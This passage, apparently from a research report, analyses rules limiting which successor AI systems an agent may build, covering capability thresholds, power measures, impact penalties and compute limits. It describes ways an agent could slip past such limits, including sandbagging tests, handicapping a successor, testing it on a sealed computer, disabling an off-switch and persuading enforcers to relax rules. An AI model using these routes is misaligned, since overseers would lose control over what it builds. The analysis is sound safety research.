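Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to respond with more ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior and outside review. The threshold's conditions are still among the most detailed attempts to define the ability a research limit would have to measure.

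The replacement condition works like dominance, so a model that outperforms every researcher at nine tenths of the job but cannot do the remaining tenth does not meet it. The condition is also hypothetical, since nobody will dismiss the whole research staff to test it. Its only number is the factor of five, and the word "fully" does not specify how well the models must do the work.

The acceleration condition involves more numbers and requires more judgment. Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because doubling research input does not always double output. The baseline is the higher of the rate that the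 company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate that it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The company has to estimate the first rate for a situation that never occurred, and it can measure the second only from increasingly old data.

In July, Anthropic also clarified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. If the overall rate of progress stays constant, the threshold is not met, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. That makes sense for a warning of runaway progress, but as a limit on successors it would allow a much better AI researcher whenever a chip shortage kept overall progress constant. The company concedes in the same revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

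Events in November 2026 show how difficult it is to measure AI's contribution to building further AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to confidential data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's benchmark index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

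A threshold of 2 lies well inside these ranges, and informed readers came down on different sides of it:

- In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated 1.97 from the confidential version of the same report.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that they had not.
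- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic's progress had crossed it.
- On November 10, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models. A document of the day before had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it.

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other about a trend. This difference makes the acceleration condition hard to use in a successor rule, because the condition measures a whole company, including its staff and chips, over several generations of models. An agent deciding whether it may build a particular system would have to forecast how that system would affect the pace of research, and outsiders would find the forecast hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI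 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### AI research as a profile of its own

A research limit compares systems in only one domain, but they may still be incomparable within it. Building AI involves many kinds of work, and current systems are much better at some than at others.

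OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. It covers what goes into research (such as the use of agents and the allocation of researchers' time), the research process, and what comes out (such as code, experiments and scores on a capability index). One part estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them without human intervention. OpenAI groups some tasks by type and others by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

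| Delegated work | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |
| Tasks of two to four hours | March, then October | 23%, then 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | March, then October | 13%, then 35% |

The tasks were real work rather than a fixed test, so the figures are relevant but hard to compare. Researchers decide what to delegate, and they may have learned to choose tasks that suit the agents. They may also delegate routine monitoring work but, for serving code, only the more awkward tasks. Selection probably can't explain the whole gap between 79 and 25 per cent, but it makes the gap an unreliable measure of the difference between the two abilities.

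Choosing what to investigate is a different kind of work. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, sorted the agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that high-level planning remained rare. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November report still criticized the agents' judgment. But they credited OpenAI's coding tool with helping to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, so the weakness may not last.

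Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar pattern. When researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude was much weaker at choosing goals. In another test, Anthropic asked models for a better next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone off course. The best model beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked points where that choice was poor.

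*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such unevenness "jaggedness" and proposes that developers measure it. Because of this unevenness, anyone setting a limit on AI research ability must again choose between comparing every component of that ability and combining the components into one score.

A combined score can miss how the components work together. Suppose research consists of two halves that take equal time, writing code and planning experiments. The builder codes ten times as fast as a person but plans no faster, so research takes 55 per cent of the original time, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The builder now makes a successor with the opposite strengths, which gives the same speedup when it works alone. A limit on overall speedup permits this successor because it is no better than its builder by that measure. But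 if each does the half it is good at, research goes ten times as fast.

A ceiling on every component would forbid that successor because it plans better than its builder. It would also forbid a program that only spots faults in training runs, if the program did so more reliably than its builder. Choosing between the dominance ban and the ceiling rule therefore poses the same dilemma within this single domain as it does across many.

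### A scale on which successors always rank lower

Measuring something more fundamental than research tasks might avoid this. Samuel Alexander, whose comparison of agents by ultrafilters came up earlier, has proposed a scale based on the idea of programs that write programs. On this scale, a machine cannot build a higher-ranked successor that it fully understands.

The scale uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. One can step down from any ordinal only finitely many times before reaching 0.

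Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, represents ordinals with computer programs. A program counts as a notation if everything it prints is also a notation, and Alexander takes the smallest set of programs that fits this description. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs it prints. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. One that prints only that program stands for 1, and one that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that runs forever, printing a notation for every counting number, stands for ω.

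A machine is truthful if everything it knows is true. Its score is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal that has a notation the machine knows to be an ordinal notation. Suppose a truthful machine X builds a truthful machine Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful.

1. Imagine asking Y to spend eternity listing notations. Since X knows Y's code, it can write a program P that prints exactly this list.
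2. Since X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list is a notation. By definition, P is then a notation too, and X knows it.
3. P stands for the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is Y's score.
4. X's score is above every ordinal for which it knows a notation, including the one for P. X therefore scores higher than Y.

X never has to run Y, so the result holds even if simulating Y would take far too much computation. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so a line of machines in which each builds and fully understands the next must also end. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, under which no line of organisms can reproduce forever from single parents.

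An agent under a limit on this score may not build a successor that scores higher than itself. The limit forbids none of the successors the theorem covers, because they always score lower than their builder. The rule would therefore permit the agent to build a system that was better at planning, persuasion and AI research in any practical sense. Requiring the agent to inspect its successor's code and verify its truthfulness would guarantee that the limit never forbids anything. Truthfulness is no safeguard in itself, because it concerns the successor's knowledge rather than its actions.

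Alexander acknowledges that the measure captures only mathematical knowledge, under the idealized assumption that a machine knows everything that follows from what it knows. A machine could be good at solving problems but poor at naming ordinals, and intelligence may have many dimensions. The child may also be faster and more useful in practice than its parent, even though it knows less in this narrow sense.

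The theorem also has exceptions. If two machines each write part of a successor and keep their parts secret from each other, neither knows the whole code, so the successor may outrank both. But if a single machine built those two and could work out the successor's code and truthfulness from theirs, the successor would still rank below that machine. An exact copy is another exception. By a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, an idealized machine that knows its own code cannot also know that it is truthful, so it cannot know that its copy is truthful.

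*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander 2019) uses the same result as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The result supports only a weak version of that conclusion. In Chalmers's terms, the ordinal score cannot serve as G for a lone builder that understands its successors, but some other capacity still could. Real builders also rarely meet the theorem's conditions. A company that trains a language model has all the model's code and weights, yet cannot prove that everything the model accepts is true.

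### Strong successors that are poor at AI research

Even with a perfect measure of research ability, a limit on that ability alone would permit successors that are dangerous in other ways. Suppose the builder scores 60 in every domain and makes a successor that scores 55 in AI research and 95 in planning and persuasion. The limit permits this successor. It cannot start an intelligence explosion through its own research, but it could manipulate an election or plan a fraud without building any more AI. It could also persuade engineers to do the research it cannot do, or persuade whoever enforces the limit to relax it.

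If an agent's job has nothing to do with AI, as at the delivery company, its successor can do the job just as well without being able to do AI research. At an AI company, the same limit would make the successor useless for much of the work. It is less certain how cleanly a builder can remove the ability, because AI research draws on programming and mathematics, which are useful almost everywhere.

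In the example with 1,000 plans, 25 of the best 50 are dangerous. If 20 of those 25 would build a better AI researcher, as might be the case at an AI company, the limit removes them and leaves five dangerous plans among the best 49. The chance of a dangerous successor then falls from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. If only five of the 25 would build a better AI researcher, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, which is higher than under the dominance ban.

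A limit on AI research ability therefore works best as one entry on a short list of dangerous abilities. Unlike the other entries, it also restricts what the successor can go on to build. It excludes few tools, since most cannot do AI research at all.

### Verdicts on the test successors

The table compares three versions of the limit. The first uses a single score for AI research without time limits. The second adapts Anthropic's acceleration condition and forbids a successor that would at least double the pace of AI progress compared with its builder. The third uses Alexander's ordinal score.

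| Successor | AI research score | Pace of AI progress | Ordinal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Planner for train timetables | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Planner for network attacks | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Generalist | Forbids | Forbids if it doubles the pace | Permits if the builder knows its code and truthfulness |
| Fast copy | Permits | Depends on the experiments | Permits |

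All three would allow the planner that attacks networks. The research score rules out the generalist because the generalist is better than its builder at AI research, as it is at many other things. A generalist that lacked only skill at AI research would still be allowed.

A limit on the pace of progress can rule out the fast copy without a separate domain for speed, but whether it does depends on how much of the research time is spent waiting. Suppose the builder spends half its research time waiting for experiments, which run no faster for the copy. The copy does the other half 100 times as fast, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.98, which is just within the limit. If waiting takes only 40 per cent of the time, the same copy speeds up research by a factor of about 2.5, which exceeds the limit.

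## Measuring a successor by what it could bring about

Every rule so far depends on which abilities someone chose to test. Another approach instead measures how wide a range of outcomes a system could cause. By this measure, a system that can shut down a power grid is powerful in that respect, whether it does so by programming, persuasion or some skill that nobody has named.

### Power as a range of lotteries

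*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes this idea precise using lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose a company will build a depot at one of three sites (north, east or west) and an agent can influence the decision. One lottery is 50 per cent for north, 30 for east and 20 for west. The agent's position determines which lotteries it can bring about, and a wider range means more power. Tarsney defines several relations that specify when one range is wider than another.

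Under **inclusion**, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. An agent that can secure any of the three sites has more power than one that can secure only north or east.

**Interiority** is a stricter condition. It requires every lottery available to the weaker position to lie strictly inside the stronger one's range, so that the range grows in every direction. Suppose a weak agent can raise any site to 50 per cent, leaving 25 for each of the others, while a strong agent can raise any site to 80 per cent, leaving 10 for each. The strong agent can match any lottery the weak one produces and then shift a little more probability from any site to any other. The earlier pair fails this condition because an agent that can already make north certain can't raise its probability any further.

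**Inclusion after relabelling** compares agents without regard to which outcomes each controls. If one agent can secure only the north site and a second can secure either the east or the west site, plain inclusion cannot rank them. But if we rename north as east, the first agent's only option becomes one of the second agent's two, so the second agent has more power. Tarsney also defines interiority after relabelling.

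Power is a convergent instrumental goal if agents with very different final goals would all find it useful. To test this, Tarsney imagines an expected-utility maximizer with a randomly generated utility function choosing between two positions. The random process must not favor any outcome or rule out any utility function, and it must almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. A power relation is weakly convergent if, under every such process, the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent always chooses that position with probability 1.

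| Power relation | Weakly convergent | Strictly convergent | Absolutely convergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interiority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inclusion after relabelling | Yes | No | No |
| Interiority after relabelling | Yes | Yes | No |

Under inclusion, only an agent whose favorite site is west gains from being able to secure all three sites instead of just north or east. The others are indifferent between the two positions and choose by coin toss. If no two sites tie, the agent picks the wider position with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Under interiority, every agent with any preference gains. For an agent that values the sites at 1, 0.5 and 0, moving from the weak position to the strong one raises expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85.

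Strict convergence fails under relabelling because an extra lottery may not change which position any agent chooses. In Tarsney's counterexample, the first position offers a single lottery with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for north, east and west. The second offers 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, or any mixture of the two. Swapping north and east turns the first position's lottery into one that the second offers, so the second counts as more powerful. But agents that prefer north to east choose the first position, and agents that prefer east to north choose the second. These preferences are equally likely, so neither position is more likely to be chosen.

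### Pairs that no relation can rank

All four relations leave many pairs unranked. Tarsney proves that no relation that ranks every pair can be even weakly convergent. With three sites, Tarsney compares a veto position with a boost position. In the veto position, the agent rules out one site and the other two get 50 per cent each. In the boost position, the agent raises one site to 60 per cent and the other two get 20 per cent each.

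| Agent | Expected utility with veto | Expected utility with boost |
|---|---|---|
| Values two sites at 1 and one at 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Values one site at 1 and two at 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Easy-to-please agents prefer the veto, and hard-to-please agents prefer the boost. A random process can meet Tarsney's conditions while producing almost only one kind of agent, and it can be either kind. A complete ranking must rank one of the two positions at least as high as the other, but for some of these processes, nearly all agents would choose the other position.

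One way to rank the two positions is by the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. The veto position scores 0.69 on this measure and the boost position 0.65, but this ranking doesn't predict what hard-to-please agents choose.

So if a builder has the veto and its successor would have the boost, the dominance ban permits the successor but the ceiling rule forbids it, just as with capability profiles. Such cases would be common because, as Tarsney acknowledges, most real actions close off some possibilities and open others.

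Comparisons of power are most reliable for successors that can get almost anything they want. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It makes every lottery available, so inclusion ranks it above every lesser position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent can raise any site's chance to 98 per cent, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent would get 0.98 from this position, far more than from the veto or the boost. The easy-to-please agent would get 0.99, only slightly less than from the veto. Inclusion still cannot rank this position against the veto, because the veto excludes a site completely, but with a tolerance of one percentage point per outcome it ranks this position above the veto.

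Whether agents would seek such power is a separate question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that many arguments move too quickly from the claim that power would help an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. An argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity.

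This objection doesn't count against a limit on successors, because the limit restricts what a system could do and doesn't depend on predicting what it will try. The objection is relevant to how often a mild optimizer would build a powerful successor. If a successor shares its builder's goal and has more power in the sense of interiority, building it scores higher than building a weaker one with the same resources. A quantilizer would therefore rank that plan higher, although the usual bound still applies.

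### From situations to successors

Tarsney ranks situations in which one agent might find itself, whereas a rule about successors has to compare two systems. Applying the relations to them takes a further step:

1. Fix a setting, including the available computers, money and network access, the people involved and how they would react, and a deadline.
2. Put the builder in this setting, give it one goal after another, and record the lottery it achieves for each.
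3. Put the successor in the same setting and do the same.
4. Compare the two ranges of lotteries.

The range has to reflect what each system can manage in practice. Tarsney's agents always find the best strategy open to them, but a real system may overlook it or pretend to, so sandbagging is as much of a problem here as in tests of ability. Nobody would let a system try to shut down a real power grid, so testers would have to rely on simulations and expert judgment for the most important outcomes.

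Step 2 also has a problem if the builder can make the successor and give it orders, because the builder can then bring about nearly everything the successor could, through the successor. The builder's range then includes the successor's, so no obedient successor counts as stronger. To avoid this, the comparison must leave building AI systems out of both ranges. A successor's skill at building AI then needs its own limit.

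This approach does handle two of the test cases well. The generalist cannot recite the alphabet backwards, but it can write a program that does, so the missing skill barely narrows the range of outcomes it can cause. To get a successor past the dominance ban, a builder would have to remove every way the successor could cause some outcome, which is much harder than removing one trivial skill. The approach also accounts for speed without making it a separate domain. If the deadline is a year, a copy that runs 100 times as fast as its builder can finish projects that would take the builder a century.

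### Counting options

A simpler way to rank two ranges is to count what they contain. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how much freedom a set of options gives a person and proposed three axioms. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, explains them in plain words:

- Any two sets with a single option give equal freedom, because neither leaves a choice.
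- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which gives more freedom.

The only ranking of finite sets that satisfies all three is by number of options. Single options tie, and adding the same option to both sides keeps the tie, so {train, red car} ties with {blue car, red car}. Replacing options one at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size tie, while a larger set always ranks above a smaller one.

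Pattanaik and Xu called this counting principle naive. A choice between a train and a car seems to give more freedom than a choice between two cars that differ only in color, even though both offer two options. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the axioms also ignore preferences. The first axiom implies that someone whose only option is to walk home is exactly as free as someone whose only option is to hop home on one leg.

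The main problem with comparing successors by counting their options is that options differ in importance. If one planner can produce 1,000 train timetables and another can carry out three attacks on a hospital's network, a count ranks the timetable planner as far more powerful. The result also depends on how one divides the options. If attacks that start at different minutes count as different options, the attacker has thousands.

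Pattanaik and Xu later proposed correcting the count for similarity by counting groups of similar options. Van Hees points out that this ignores how different the groups are, so a blue train and a red bus give as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Van Hees tried a condition that is more sensitive to such differences. It compares two sets after the same new option is added to both. If the sets gave equal freedom before, the one further from the new option now gives more. If one set gave more freedom before, it still does, as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.

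This leads to a contradiction, even though it sounds reasonable. For example, the options could be holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, where an option's distance from a set is its distance from the nearest member.

1. The sets {1} and {4} tie, because neither leaves a choice.
2. Three weeks is further from one week than from four, so {1, 3} gives more freedom than {3, 4}.
3. Two weeks is one week away from the nearest member of each of these sets, so adding it keeps their order. Hence {1, 2, 3} gives more freedom than {2, 3, 4}.
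4. Starting again from {1} and {4} but adding two weeks first and three weeks afterwards gives the opposite result.

Van Hees found similar contradictions for other ways of measuring distance, although other theories of diversity avoid them by starting from different assumptions. Even a successful theory of diversity would only partly solve the problem for successors, because it would not measure harm, which is why an attack on a hospital matters more than a new timetable. One could weight the options by harm, but the weights would then largely decide the ranking, as they do in a capability index.

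### Putting a price on changes in power

Attainable utility preservation avoids comparing two systems. It looks only at the agent and reduces its reward whenever an action changes how much it could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed it as a protection against badly specified rewards. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which need not resemble what people really want. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and pursued only goal i from then on. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

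penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward R becomes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent that does nothing could achieve 10, 20 and 10 on three auxiliary goals, and an action would change these figures to 30, 25 and 5. Ignoring sign, the changes add up to 30, which is 75 per cent of the original total of 40. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for the action is 0.67 × 0.75, or about 0.5 units of reward.

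The penalty counts gains as well as losses because the designers need to be able to correct the agent. An agent that expects to be shut down could achieve more by preventing the shutdown. If only losses counted, the agent would incur no penalty for hiding from its operators.

Turner and colleagues compare each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that step. They do this because an agent that compared the present with a world in which it had never acted might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to cancel the change.

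Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where an agent could reach its goal with or without a harmful side effect, such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. However, the version that learned without a model of its environment still disabled its off-switch, because the penalty covered only the next step and most of the gain came later. They suggest fixing this by comparing longer stretches of action and inaction.

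The method penalizes an agent for building a successor, whereas the earlier rules banned it from doing so. The penalty should be large if an obedient and powerful successor would let the agent achieve far more on many goals.

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who had made the original argument about satisficers, showed that this protection has a structural weakness. The penalty is based on what the agent itself could achieve, but an agent and a separate system working together can always achieve at least as much as the agent alone, and possibly much more. The consequences differ for gains and losses.

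Suppose the agent could achieve 40 on some auxiliary goal if it does nothing. With a separate system in the world, the agent alone could achieve 42, but the two together could achieve 90. The penalty counts a gain of 2, although the real gain is 50. If the agent alone could instead achieve only 30, the pair could still achieve at least 30, so the real loss is at most the 10 that the penalty counts. A penalty on lost power therefore covers at least the pair's whole loss, while a penalty on gained power may miss most of the pair's gain. Armstrong remarked that the reverse would have been better for keeping an agent's impact low.

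The penalty still gives some protection against gains, because it limits how far the two systems actually advance the auxiliary goals. But it doesn't limit how far they could advance those goals if they tried, which a limit on power is supposed to do.

Turner replied in the same year with a redesigned penalty that drops the auxiliary goals and measures how much better the agent becomes at earning its own reward. He reasoned that an agent seeks power in order to do better at its own goal, so penalizing that improvement removes the motive. Auxiliary goals are only a proxy for power, and a clever agent may gain power in ways they do not capture, whereas the agent's own reward is not a proxy. The new penalty counts only gains, ignores reward the agent earns at the current step, and divides the gain by the loss from one step of inaction. In the off-switch grid world, the agent disabled the switch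 under the original penalty at every λ up to 1, but under the new one only at λ up to 0.125.

The reply removes one weakness, but three problems remain for successors. First, the penalty still measures the agent's own ability, which depends on what the agent will be free to do later, and the agent's choices can affect that freedom. Armstrong raised this point, and Turner largely accepted it and listed it as unsolved. Second, the new measure ignores power that is irrelevant to the agent's reward. If an agent works for a delivery company, a successor that could disable a power grid but was no better at shortening delivery times would add nothing to the agent's penalty. The agent would have no special reason to build such a successor, but a quantilizer might still do so if its base distribution contained the plan. Third, Turner has since called it a misconception that a reward function specifies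 what a trained system aims for. If the system's aim differs from its reward, the reward is only a stand-in for that aim after all.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the method to language models and lists three limitations of the original: it requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

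### Verdicts on the test successors

The table shows whether one system's range of outcomes includes another's, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Each system works alone for a year on a computer with internet access, except in the last column, where the computer is sealed off from the outside world. The full list of outcomes includes a railway running on the best possible timetable and a long outage of a major computer network, and the builder cannot reliably cause either.

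| Successor | Dominance ban, all outcomes | Ceiling rule, all outcomes | Ceiling rule, harmful outcomes | Ceiling rule, harmful outcomes, sealed computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Planner for train timetables | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Planner for network attacks | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Generalist | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
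| Fast copy | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

A ceiling on harmful outcomes gets all five cases right when the systems are online. Counting options would also forbid the generalist and the fast copy, since they can do everything their builder can and more, but whether it would forbid the planners depends on how one divides the options. Attainable utility preservation doesn't allow or forbid any of the five, because it only sets a penalty.

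The last column shows a gap that only this family of definitions has. No system can cause any of the harmful outcomes on a sealed computer, so even the most dangerous successor counts as no stronger than its builder. Power depends on the surroundings as well as on the system. In one of Tarsney's examples, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each has absolute power over the order because the others would give way to any suggestion of different toppings. The same person would have hardly any power among stubborn friends.

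A successor that fails to influence wary testers may still strongly influence trusting customers. Suppose that the builder and the successor can each raise the chance that a skeptical committee chooses their preferred depot site to 50 per cent. With a deferential committee, the builder can raise it to 60 per cent and the successor to 95. If they are compared using the skeptical committee, they are equal, so the rule permits the successor.

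A mild optimizer could easily end up in this gap. Engineers routinely test new systems in isolation before connecting them to anything, so plans that do the same may have a high probability under the base distribution even if nobody is trying to get around a rule. In the example with 1,000 plans and q = 0.05, suppose the ceiling on harmful outcomes removes 21 of the 25 dangerous plans, and the other four build successors that become dangerous only in surroundings the test leaves out. The chance of a dangerous successor is then about 8 per cent. If the test uses only a sealed computer, the rule removes none of the 25, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

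Testers can narrow the gap by comparing the systems in several settings, including some that offer more access and trust than the successor is likely to get. Like each added domain, each added setting can only tighten the ceiling rule but may loosen the dominance ban. But nobody can list every setting in advance, because a successor can change its surroundings by winning people's trust or gaining access to more computers.

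## Limiting the resources a successor is built from and runs on

Under a resource limit, an agent may not build a successor that takes more of some resource, such as computation, than the agent itself did. Engineers can count the computation that goes into a successor before the successor exists. The count doesn't depend on the successor's surroundings, which affect the range of outcomes it can cause, or on how much of its ability it uses, which affects its test scores.

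A limit on the computing power used for training is practical because large training runs need a lot of planning. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can tell early on whether a model will cross a legal threshold.

A resource limit also removes the benefit of handicapping a successor. Training a generalist takes the same amount of computation whether or not it can recite the alphabet backwards, and sandbagging doesn't change that amount. A builder could underreport the resources it used, but the data center's operator can keep a separate record.

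### Four kinds of resource

A limit could apply to any of four quantities:

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a system.
- Inference compute is the number of operations it takes to run the system, per second or per task.
- Memory holds the system while it runs.
- Money pays for the other three, and for data and staff.

Two systems can be incomparable in resources, just as they can in abilities. A successor might take half as much compute to train as its builder did but use 20 times as much on every task. Under a dominance ban on resources, a builder could train a successor with 100 times its own training compute, as long as the successor used slightly less memory. A ceiling on every resource would prevent this. It would also permit most tools, unlike a ceiling on every ability, because tools such as pocket calculators need almost no resources.

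### Effective compute

Raw compute is an imperfect measure because some training methods produce more capability per operation than others. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying raw compute by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a builder took 10^25 operations to train. Its successor takes half as many, but with a method four times as efficient, so its effective compute is twice the builder's. If a successor may not exceed its builder's compute, this one is allowed when the limit applies to raw compute but not when it applies to effective compute.

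Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full set of safety tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one. A model met this standard if it showed either a fourfold increase in effective compute on tests in risky domains or six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and similar improvements. Because each model was compared with the last fully tested one, small increases added up until they triggered new tests.

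A fourfold increase in effective compute was a modest step at the time. Anthropic roughly estimated that the effective compute of frontier models had grown 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes less than five months. The estimate multiplied yearly factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training.

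Anthropic's definition gives up the main advantage of a resource limit because it requires testing the model, at least partway through training. A K-fold increase in effective compute meant the improvement in test performance that would come from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. The problems of sandbagging and of choosing the tests therefore return. The six-month condition counted calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to measure improvements from tuning, but an agent that works 100 times as fast as a person could do six months of tuning in two days.

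Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version no longer has a numerical trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed. Effective compute now appears only in an example that explains the threshold for automated AI research.

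A judgment can account for things a formula misses, but it depends on who makes it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would trigger burdensome safeguards or even a pause. An agent that wants to build a successor would have a similar reason not to judge that successor significantly more capable.

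### Thresholds in law

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and therefore classes it as posing systemic risk. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

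California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks one day, and left them to future legislation. Like the EU, California uses compute to identify the leading models rather than the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

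### How far a fixed limit drifts

As training methods improve, a fixed number of operations produces a more capable system. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a model's capability as k × ln(compute) + b, where b reflects the quality of the training methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was 0.168. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

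*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, one of them for running models instead of training them, and gets a factor of 2.5. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each of several capability levels, and averages the trends using subjective weights. The median trend gives a lower factor of 16.

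The figure could also be much lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose benefits grow with compute. These were the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Tadepalli calculates that the gains that don't depend on scale amount to a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 per cent a year.

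The table shows how these rates would affect a limit of 10^25 operations. The last column gives the lower limit needed after two years to keep out the same systems.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Factor after two years | Equivalent limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, gains independent of scale | 1.09 | 1.2 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 | 6 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 34 | 3 × 10^23 |
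| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 100 | 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 3,300 | 3 × 10^21 |

The lowest estimate may be relevant to an agent that can never use more compute than its builder did. If most progress comes from scaling up known inventions, such an agent would miss most of that progress. However, Epoch AI notes that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and suggests better data as the likely reason. A single new invention could also suddenly make the limit much looser. A factor of 6 to 100 over two years seems reasonable for planning, but it leaves the right limit uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

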